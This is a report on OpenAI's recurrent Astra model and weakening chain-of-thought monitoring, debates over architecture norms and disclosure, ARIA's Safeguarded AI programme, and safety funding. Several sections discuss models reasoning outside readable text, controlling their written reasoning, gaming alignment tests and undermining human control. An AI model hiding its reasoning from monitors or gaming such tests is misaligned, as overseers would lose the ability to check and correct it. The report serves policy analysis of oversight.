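On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on monitoring chains of thought. He gave three reasons. Models were getting better at reasoning without text and at controlling their written reasoning, two trends that he and colleagues reported on in November. The third reason was that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. He wanted widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

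Other OpenAI staff asked for an agreement specifically on architecture. Tomek Korbak, who had moved from the UK AI Security Institute to OpenAI since the 2025 paper, wrote that he would love the leading laboratories to commit to never training a frontier-scale recurrent model, or any other kind that people could not monitor. He did not think Astra was such a model.

By early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have made a binding promise of this kind. The closest is in Astra's system card, where OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but does not specify the limit. OpenAI also describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research, which does not bind it to achieve that goal.

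OpenAI's policy of not grading reasoning during training is also only an aim. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic has reported a similar accident. Even a laboratory that wants to follow a norm can break it by mistake, so a promise is worth more if the developer can check its own training runs.

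Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new depth figure, so the public cannot tell whether the newer model uses more loops. OpenAI released the model despite this further decline in monitorability, so either the decline did not reach the unstated limit or the company thought it had enough other evidence of alignment.

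### Restricting designs or measuring results

A stronger norm could restrict the architecture by capping opaque serial depth or forbidding loops. Since depth can be known before training, an auditor with access to the design would only have to compare it with the limit.

The difficulty is choosing how many operations a model may perform in sequence without writing something readable. Fabien Roger of Anthropic once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if the number is no more than 100,000. Roger estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400, so this limit would allow 250 times as many. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks such limits give a false sense of security. He has asked specialists in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies what networks of simple operations can compute, and they agree that limiting the number of sequential operations achieves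 little unless the limit is very low. Existing models may already exceed such a limit.

Banning loops would avoid the argument over numbers. But it would forbid a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice and permit a 64-layer model that runs them once, although the looped model is probably no harder to monitor. The best argument for treating loops more strictly is that adding loops later is easier than adding layers. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one at considerable expense, while a looped model may need only a new setting and a little extra training.

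Rules on architecture also do not address the other causes of harder-to-read reasoning. A developer could obey a strict depth limit while all three of the causes Pachocki identified remained.

The alternative is to let developers build what they like, provided observers can still monitor the result. This covers every cause of declining monitorability and leaves room for remedies. For instance, if the training method that Bakker and Anwar tested worked on a looped model, banning looped models might sacrifice performance for very little gain in safety.

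But by the time a developer can test a finished model, the developer has paid for the training and may have customers waiting, so it has strong reasons to release the model whatever the tests find. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training. Testing small prototypes would give even earlier warning, though a problem might appear only in the full-size model.

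Good tests are also hard to design. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has improved a model's aims or just taught it to do well on the tests. Monitorability is narrower, and OpenAI's published code helps in measuring it. Still, other laboratories may hesitate to base their release decisions on a competitor's test.

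A rule could use both kinds of evidence. Before training a model that exceeded a certain depth, a developer would have to show with prototypes that people could still monitor it. This seems better than a ban, because a safe new design could pass, and better than testing only the finished model, because the developer would have less money at stake when it learned the result.

Some institutions for enforcing such a rule are starting to appear. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market.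 The report covers internal and external evaluations and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. OpenAI has signed, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). But TNW points out that inputs and outputs are what would remain if a model stopped reasoning in text.

### Redwood Research's plan for architecture reports

Nobody can enforce a rule about architecture without knowing what the laboratories are building. On 10 September, nine days after the Astra report, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should disclose:

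1. Companies would regularly publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes models that only their own staff use. They could give depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, using the calculation that Sheffield and colleagues developed or another published method. They would also describe any channels through which AI agents exchange internal numbers instead of text.
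2. About every six months, they would share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.
3. Each company would publish a policy that identifies worrying architectures, states what evidence would show that one is safe after all, and explains how the company weighs performance against monitorability. It would also indicate how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to such designs.

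Including unreleased models matters most, because a company can drop a research prototype far more easily than a finished product. If the public hears about a new architecture only at release, the company has already made its decision. Outside evaluators might not need to see the designs, since they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them.

Redwood Research accepts that its plan would reveal some of the companies' intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies it. A depth figure reveals little about how to build a model, but news that a rival had put a large share of its researchers on looped designs would be a strong hint that those designs work. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised a related concern about the press coverage of Astra, arguing that public disclosure of technical methods helps advanced capabilities spread. Confidential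 reports to an auditor would reduce the risk of copying, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

Some people at OpenAI also want outside scrutiny. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined the company, complained that people were arguing about Astra on social media with almost no facts. He compared this to debating a public company's finances without audited accounts, and called for laws to establish independent technical assessments.

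### Is readable reasoning too fragile to defend?

Achiam also questioned the campaign's aim. He thought the effort to protect chains of thought had been worthwhile, but that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard. He argued that laboratories that coordinated around it would be relying on something certain to fail. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, agreed and predicted that within a year, tools that read a model's internal numbers would work at least as well as reading its chain of thought.

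Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and nothing can replace it. Greenblatt doubted roon's forecast. He thought internal tools might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring within a year, but only if chains of thought became nearly worthless. Nanda, whose field would supply the replacement, called chains of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability.

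Written reasoning is also readable by non-experts, an advantage that would be hard to replace. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that ordinary people immediately understand a chain of thought as the model's notes, and that such notes can alarm or convince them. A chart of internal activity needs an expert to interpret it. This difference could matter a lot if safety researchers ever have to persuade a government that a model is dangerous.

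Achiam is probably right about the long run, since OpenAI's own research points to a decline that no architecture rule would stop. But Shavit's reply is a better guide to what laboratories should do now, because even a year or two of readable reasoning would be valuable if models become much more powerful in that time, as many people at these companies expect. Achiam's argument is more useful as a warning against putting all of a laboratory's safety effort into one technique. Pachocki, who calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet, wants to combine it with monitors that read models' internal numbers.

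### Did the norm fail or keep the depth low?

One can argue that the effort failed. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and its chief scientist helped write the 2025 appeal. Yet about seven months after the Forum's advice, a leak revealed that OpenAI's new model used a technique from the family that both the appeal and the advice warned about. Hashim reports that some critics thought no company should take even a small step in this direction, because a norm against trading monitorability for performance works best without exceptions. Once OpenAI had taken that step, the argument became about how many loops are too many, and the industry had never agreed on a limit.

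There is also evidence that the norm kept the depth low. Geiping and colleagues ran their model with up to 64 loops, while *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four. The Information and OpenAI researchers both said that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. OpenAI also responded to the outcry within hours with a statement about Astra's depth, a detail that companies usually keep secret.

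However, OpenAI had its own reasons for restraint. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, ten months before the joint appeal, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says it did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to prevent competitors from copying the model. OpenAI also uses chains of thought to supervise its own agents, so it would lose a valuable tool if that reasoning became unreadable.

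A few loops may also work best. Newer published looped models use far fewer than the 32 that Geiping and colleagues averaged in training. Ouro, from 2025, used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. These figures come from a summary that an AI model wrote for the same commentary, and nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading model. If the pattern holds for the largest models, OpenAI's engineers would have chosen a small number of loops even without a norm.

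The industry's norm applied only "all else equal", which left OpenAI free to do what it did. Calling this a failure assumes a stricter norm, which existed mainly in the critics' expectations. But the norm was probably not the main reason for Astra's low depth, since OpenAI would probably have limited looping anyway for as long as it depended on reading its models' thoughts. The norm may have made that limit somewhat firmer, and it almost certainly led OpenAI to disclose more, and sooner. The norm will face a harder test if someone finds that fifty loops make a leading model much better, because a laboratory that has never stated its limit can raise it without telling anyone.

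Records from inside OpenAI could show how much the norm mattered. If the company trained versions with more loops, found that they performed better and rejected them because they were harder to monitor, then safety concerns changed the architecture. If it never tried more loops, or tried them and gained nothing, Astra's low depth is weak evidence that the norm influenced its design.

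## Government research programmes for safer AI designs

Governments can pay for AI designs that no company would fund, but most of their money has gone to making existing kinds of AI safer or easier to understand. The most ambitious exception is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to back research that is unlikely to happen without it. In November 2025, before work on it had begun, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was meant to train a safer kind of system.

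### A gatekeeper that demands proof

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued that developers learn much less from tests that find no dangerous behaviour than from tests that find some, because users will try things that the testers didn't (Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*). To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the test, so Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that would cover every plausible set of starting conditions.

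Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of designs "guaranteed safe" AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof. For an electricity grid, ARIA's version would have worked roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants build a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are uncertain about. People review every change to it.
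2. They write a specification that defines harm and sets a limit on its probability.
3. Developers turn a copy of a leading AI model into a specialised controller for the grid, and train it so that its behaviour is easy to verify.
4. Another adapted model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes the proof down as a certificate.
5. A small, simple program checks the certificate. People can verify this program themselves, so they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof.
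6. While the controller runs, a monitor looks for signs that the real grid differs from the model. If the safety checks fail, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification:

chance that the AI harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing < 1 in 10,000

Suppose the model of the grid contains a million equally likely scenarios. The controller prevents harm in 500 of them, causes it in 80 and makes no difference in the rest. Only the 80 count, so the probability is 0.8 in 10,000 and the controller passes. If it caused harm in 120 scenarios, it would fail despite still preventing far more harm than it caused. Someone has to decide whether this rule is right, and ARIA set aside part of the programme for social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

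A proof is only as good as its model of the world. If the engineers forget that someone could tamper with the grid's sensors, the certificate will be mathematically correct but may be useless. Dalrymple acknowledged that most people considered such guarantees impossible or impractical. Human review and the monitor in step 6 would catch some mistakes, but neither is guaranteed by a proof.

ARIA's plan was only partly a different paradigm. Every AI component would begin as an ordinary leading model, whereas LawZero wants to change how the underlying predictor learns. ARIA's approach differed in the special training in step 3 and in how people would use the result. It imagined keeping powerful models inside a secure facility and releasing only the narrower systems they helped to produce.

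Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and companies believed was possible. In a simple game-theory model, they could rationally agree to confine powerful AI in this way if the research took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. Dalrymple estimated that people currently expected it to take 30 years and deliver 3%, and that successful demonstrations might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. These figures were guesses, but by this reasoning a fairly small programme might affect the whole field if it convinced enough people to take the safer route together.

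### How ARIA planned to spend the money

The programme had three parts, for tools, machine learning and applications. The tools included a common mathematical language for describing systems and proofs about them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, mostly led by university mathematicians and computer scientists.

For the applications, ARIA offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects and planned to spend another £8.4 million on two to four working products (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024)). It chose nine pilot teams, two led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

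The largest single award was to be £18 million for machine learning, or 31% of the budget. ARIA wanted one organisation to do all this work in 2026 and 2027, and its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set unusual conditions. The host had to be a British non-profit with a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity, and it needed security strong enough to prevent leaks of model weights. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves but could set up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA was in effect trying to found a small safety-focused laboratory, with less money than LawZero has raised.

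### The change of course

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA was due to announce its decision on 17 November. On 28 November it published an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which Dalrymple explained why there would be no award. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help. When Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, its chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

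Nora Ammann, who later took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which would now cover software, hardware and scientific models as well as physical systems like power grids. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives a technical reason for the change and also a political one, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

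By then, ARIA had also dropped the second phase of the applications work, though it let the pilots finish. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that events had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. If anyone can download a dangerous model, a gatekeeper protects people only from developers who choose to use it.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
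|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | ARIA cancelled the award and moved the money to tools |
| Applications, pilots | £5.4 million for about ten teams | ARIA funded nine teams and let them finish |
| Applications, working products | £8.4 million for two to four teams | ARIA cancelled the call for proposals |
| Cybersecurity | Nothing | ARIA offered £20 million in May 2026 |

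The two cancelled items came to £26.4 million, or 45% of the programme's budget.

The new cybersecurity teams write important software and prove that an attacker cannot make it misbehave in specified ways. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes their eight-week work cycle. A team spends six weeks building and verifying its software, then a separate team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone uses the last week to review the results and choose the next target. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

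AI could make such proofs much less laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a 2025 test with 12,504 specifications, ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language designed for proofs but only 27% in another. A simple checker can confirm the result regardless of how the model found it.

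In 2024 ARIA excluded verified software from its applications funding because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA is supposed to fund work that others would not do, so its earlier reasoning suggests that the new projects are more likely to have happened without it. ARIA could reply that AI has since made it feasible to verify much larger programs and has made protection against cyberattacks more urgent. Both are good reasons to do the work, but they also give companies more reason to pay for it themselves.

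### A failed alternative or a sensible move?

One can see the change as a failed attempt to build an alternative, which ended before anyone had tried the design at the intended scale. The machine-learning team was supposed to show that a controller with guarantees could outperform one without them, and the product teams were supposed to show that somebody would use it. ARIA cancelled both efforts before they started. It also stopped relying on international agreement, which was the main way a few demonstrations could have changed the whole field. Whether a guaranteed-safe system could compete with an ordinary one is as uncertain as it was in 2024.

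A more favourable view is that ARIA moved its money to the part of its programme that works with whichever models prevail. A proof checker works the same way whether the proof came from a transformer that reasons in English or a looped model whose reasoning nobody can read. ARIA will also release its tools openly so that laboratories can use them to train models. Dalrymple points out that a proof has to cover every case, so it is harder for a model to cheat on a proof than on a set of tests. The tools might therefore improve how laboratories train their models, although they would also make the dominant kind of AI more capable.

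Dalrymple's argument that the necessary abilities would arrive anyway is convincing for only some steps of the original design. AI companies want systems that are good at mathematics and programming, so these systems will keep improving at writing formal models and finding proofs. The companies have much less reason to train controllers that are easy to verify, which was step 3, the step that would have changed the AI systems themselves. Ammann's plan still includes tools for proofs about neural networks and, eventually, certified controllers for physical systems, but no large team dedicated to training such controllers.

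ARIA probably made the right decision about its money. A new organisation with £18 million and two years would have struggled to keep up with laboratories that spend billions, and it would have depended on their models anyway. But the agency also gave up most of its chance to influence which paradigm prevails. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, it switched from funding something close to a substitute to funding a defensive technology. Because a verified firewall can limit the damage from a hostile AI system of any design, it gives developers no incentive to choose a different design.

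The public account comes from the people who made the decision, and neither Dalrymple nor Ammann describes the applications that ARIA received. If the applications were weak, we can infer little about the idea from the decision. The decision would be better evidence that a small public programme cannot sustain an alternative if ARIA turned down a strong team with a credible plan because leading models were improving so fast.

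### Programmes that left the paradigm alone

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 and spent roughly $75 million on it. Eleven teams built systems whose decisions came with explanations, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams tried alternatives to opaque networks that were easier to interpret. Others trained networks to generate explanations of their decisions or used a simpler model to approximate a complicated one. DARPA's overall aim was to help soldiers and analysts use machine learning sensibly rather than to replace deep learning.

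In a 2021 retrospective, DARPA's David Gunning and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and no single method worked for every user and task. The programme produced a collection of software tools and helped fund David Bau's research at MIT on what individual units in image networks respond to. Interpretability researchers at AI companies now ask similar questions about language models. Some of this work would have happened without DARPA, since LIME, one of the most popular explanation tools, appeared in 2016, before the programme's teams started work. The programme did not stop developers from building larger and more opaque networks.

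The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with $20 million, partly from the private funder Open Philanthropy. It awarded $10.9 million in a first round of grants that year. The NSF asked for evidence that an entire system would behave safely, even in situations its designers had not foreseen. Researchers could work on robots, vehicles or language models and choose their own methods, so the programme did not favour any paradigm. It has mainly produced academic papers, and no leading developer seems to have publicly credited it with a change of architecture.

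The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is newer and has grown faster. It started in the summer of 2025 with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics.

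According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects must address either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. Applicants could propose a new paradigm to address the second problem, but they don't have to. The grants are also small, averaging about £450,000, so ARIA's cancelled award would have paid for 40 of them. Many small grants are a good way to explore ideas when nobody knows which will work, but none of these could pay for a large training run. OpenAI, which provides about a fifth of the money, has more use for methods it can apply to its own models than for a rival design, though there is no sign that it chose the projects.

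| Programme | Dates | Budget | Did it seek a different paradigm? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | 2024–2027 | £59 million | Partly, until November 2025 | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work and moved to tools and cybersecurity |
| Explainable AI (US) | 2017–2021 | About $75 million | A few teams did | Tools and studies of how people use explanations |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | From 2023 | $20 million | No | Academic research |
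| Alignment Project (UK) | From 2025 | £27 million in the first round | It allows one but doesn't ask for it | 60 projects, too recent to judge |

Governments have put more money into examining the models that companies already build. In October 2026 Britain promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), twice the entire budget of Safeguarded AI.

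None of these records shows what the researchers would have done without the money. A mathematician with an ARIA grant might have studied the same problem with a different grant or left the field. By September 2026 ARIA listed at least seven of its theory projects as closed, but that label could mean either that the researchers had finished or that ARIA had stopped paying them.

Results can also arrive long after the spending ends. About a decade ago, another DARPA programme, HACMS, used mathematical proofs to secure the software of vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Professional attackers could not break the verified parts, but the method was too slow and expensive for most software at the time. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive, and ARIA cites HACMS as its main evidence that the new cybersecurity work can succeed.

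## Grant and career records: where safety money and researchers went

Private donors give AI safety much more money than government research programmes do, but they spend most of it on similar work. Their technical grants mainly pay people to test, interpret or control conventional large language models. Safety researchers have mostly built their careers around the same kind of model, and a few of their job moves helped it spread.

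### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people) in 2024. The figure rose to $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

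Only part of this safety funding pays for technical research. Open Philanthropy's records for 2024 list $28 million in technical safety grants, according to a LessWrong count quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. About 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure existing models without changing their design.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who want to apply for or give grants, covers the other main donors. Many of its figures are estimates.

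| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical research, security and field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | About $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Legal and technical limits on AI |
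| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million | Academic research on leading models |

The digest's figures total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including smaller funders and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

None of these donors has made a new paradigm its main goal. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, which would restrain AI of any design. The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest in the dominant design's success because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes the first 27 projects in Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, which develop ways of testing and evaluating language models. In 2026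 Schmidt Sciences offered grants that could reach or exceed $5 million for predicting, measuring and overseeing the behaviour of frontier systems.

The clearest exception is several donors' support for LawZero, but the total LawZero has raised is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

### A grant to a laboratory

Open Philanthropy made its most direct attempt to influence a laboratory in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy mainly hoped that a partnership would let it influence how OpenAI approached safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant did not pay for any particular research.

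OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI would very probably have built large language models without the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which then included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Board seats gave people concerned about safety a vote on who ran the company, but there is no public sign that they ever used their seats to change the architecture of its models.

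### Sorting one call for proposals

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes 21 research areas, marking some as favourites and others as areas where proposals would face a high bar. The table separates research on existing kinds of language model from research on changing the design.

| Kind of research | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
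|---|---|---|---|
| Study, test or repair existing kinds of model | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| Design models that are easier to read | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Open to any approach | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All eight favourites are in the first row, and all three areas with a high bar are in the other two rows. A few classifications are debatable. For example, one of the 17 areas covers new ways of training models to resist hostile inputs, which changes the training but not the basic approach.

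In the first of the two design areas, "externalizing reasoning", Open Philanthropy wanted small models that can do very little in a single pass through their layers but become much stronger when they write out long chains of thought. It asked applicants to go further in this direction than companies already had a commercial reason to go. Few funders' criteria account so explicitly for what would happen without the grant.

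The other area covers more transparent architectures. Applicants had to propose building a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. GPT-3 has 2,500 times as many. Work funded on these terms could show that a design works at all, but would be unlikely to persuade a laboratory that it works at the scale of a leading model.

Coefficient Giving set the high bar because it thought transparent architectures have had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It advised anyone with a second idea to apply under another heading. It gave a similar warning about "moonshots", entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems, but offered grants of three to six months to develop them.

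The count covers what the funder asked for, which may differ from what it funded. However, the funder's largest recent grants fit the same pattern. It has approved $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The Redwood Research grant may still help preserve part of the paradigm, because the organisation wants companies to disclose architectures that make reasoning harder to read.

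Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants to do research that the laboratories don't. It believes that their safety research has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely experimental. It will study why neural networks learn what they do, and look for training methods with mathematical guarantees, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their claims. Its founders observe that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. If Resolution succeeds, developers might train their models differently, but the models would probably still be large neural networks.

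### How much a laboratory spends

The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. OpenAI's spending has grown since then. At the early 2025 rate, Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments would have paid for nine or ten days of OpenAI's research and development, and the $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 would pay for about seven weeks.

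This gap matters less for research on existing models than for research on rival designs. Studying a downloaded model can cost well under a million dollars. Testing a rival design at a convincing size costs far more, because the team has to train a model from scratch. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

Even so, lack of money no longer fully explains the shortage of such tests. The grant to Resolution is larger than Altman's minimum figure for the cost of GPT-4, so donors could now afford to train at least one rival model that expensive, but they have chosen to fund other things. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* rules out large training runs. The organisation will spend the money on researchers, AI systems that help with proofs and experiments, and small and medium-sized tests.

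### What small, early grants did

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the charity project that ran it. The grants averaged about $42,000 and often went to one person or a new project. The fund closed in 2026, and a successor will make similar grants.

Arthur's theory suggests that small sums have the most influence early on, and some grants fit this pattern. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) traces the results of grants that Manifund let individual researchers make. In 2023 these researchers gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how networks learn and whose leaders later helped to found Resolution. The same year they gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom. Neuronpedia and Bloom went on to build widely used interpretability tools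 together, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use Neuronpedia's software.

These grants probably strengthened the existing paradigm, because better tools make opaque networks easier to defend.

Manifund calculates that its grant to Timaeus would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, if it had bought shares in a company whose price rose when Coefficient Giving funded Resolution. This figure measures whether later donors agreed with earlier ones, not whether the research made AI safer. Timaeus also had other supporters: Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to it of almost $1.6 million. Timaeus might therefore have started without Manifund, though perhaps later.

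### Researchers who changed laboratories

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and took with them much of the experience of building GPT-3. Tallinn led their first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, more than three times the total that the Long-Term Future Fund ever gave away. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a safety funder now called Macroscopic. Several of the main donors to safety research therefore helped finance a second company that trained large language models.

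In interviews conducted in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, some safety experts said their movement had been wrong to support leading AI companies, because this encouraged a race. Anthropic's defenders can point to its interpretability research, which might have been much smaller at a company with other founders. Both the race and the research strengthened the existing paradigm, because the race improved its products and the research made them easier to examine.

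A single researcher can also bring a paradigm from one laboratory to another. Karen Hao reports that soon after joining DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, Irving circulated a memo on the benefits of scaling up language models. DeepMind put more resources into the idea after GPT-3 appeared the next year. GPT-3's success was probably the stronger influence, but Irving had already made the case inside the company.

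The departures of 2024 mostly moved safety work between laboratories. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a large share of the company's computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic to lead similar research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

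These departures did not create a visible alternative to large neural networks. OpenAI lost people who might have argued against a risky design, and some of them joined Anthropic. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, may yet develop an alternative, but it keeps its design secret. Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, left for Meta in 2025.

### Training programmes and the size of the field

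MATS, a training programme based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* says that 78% of MATS graduates work on alignment and that more than 40% of participants in Anthropic's fellowship go on to full-time jobs. Both figures are rough, and neither separates people who study existing models from those who try to replace them. But newcomers usually learn their mentors' methods, and most of the jobs are at organisations that build or test language models. For example, MATS graduates helped to found Timaeus and Apollo Research, and Apollo tests leading companies' models for deception.

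The number of people working full-time on technical AI safety rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 by 2025. The number working on policy and other non-technical matters rose from about 100 to 500. These estimates mainly count staff at organisations devoted to AI safety, so they miss many academics. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley thought the figure for the center was far too low.

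The number of technical researchers doubled in about three years, while Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in one. EA Funds now considers organisations scarcer than money. The shortage of organisations favours established lines of research, because a funder in a hurry can most easily give large sums to groups that already have staff and a plan. Resolution, which hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, admits that it may worsen the shortage by hiring experienced researchers whom other new groups need.

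### What safety researchers expect

Researchers may also concentrate on language models because they expect the first very powerful systems to resemble them. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 safety experts what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected a system not radically different from models like GPT-4, four expected something quite different, and the others gave no clear answer.

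Two of the seven thought that researchers should concentrate on the current paradigm even if it was unlikely to get that far, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist yet. This is a sensible way to choose experiments, but it gives researchers little reason to build such a system themselves.

The doubters included Daniel Filan, who noted that many people once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and thought people might now be making the same mistake about language models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected that models would probably need a deeper recurrent architecture to handle ideas that are hard to put into words. More than two years later, he was one of the sharpest critics of OpenAI's reported use of recurrence in Astra. If a critic of recurrence could see its appeal that early, OpenAI probably didn't need safety researchers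 to encourage it to try the technique.

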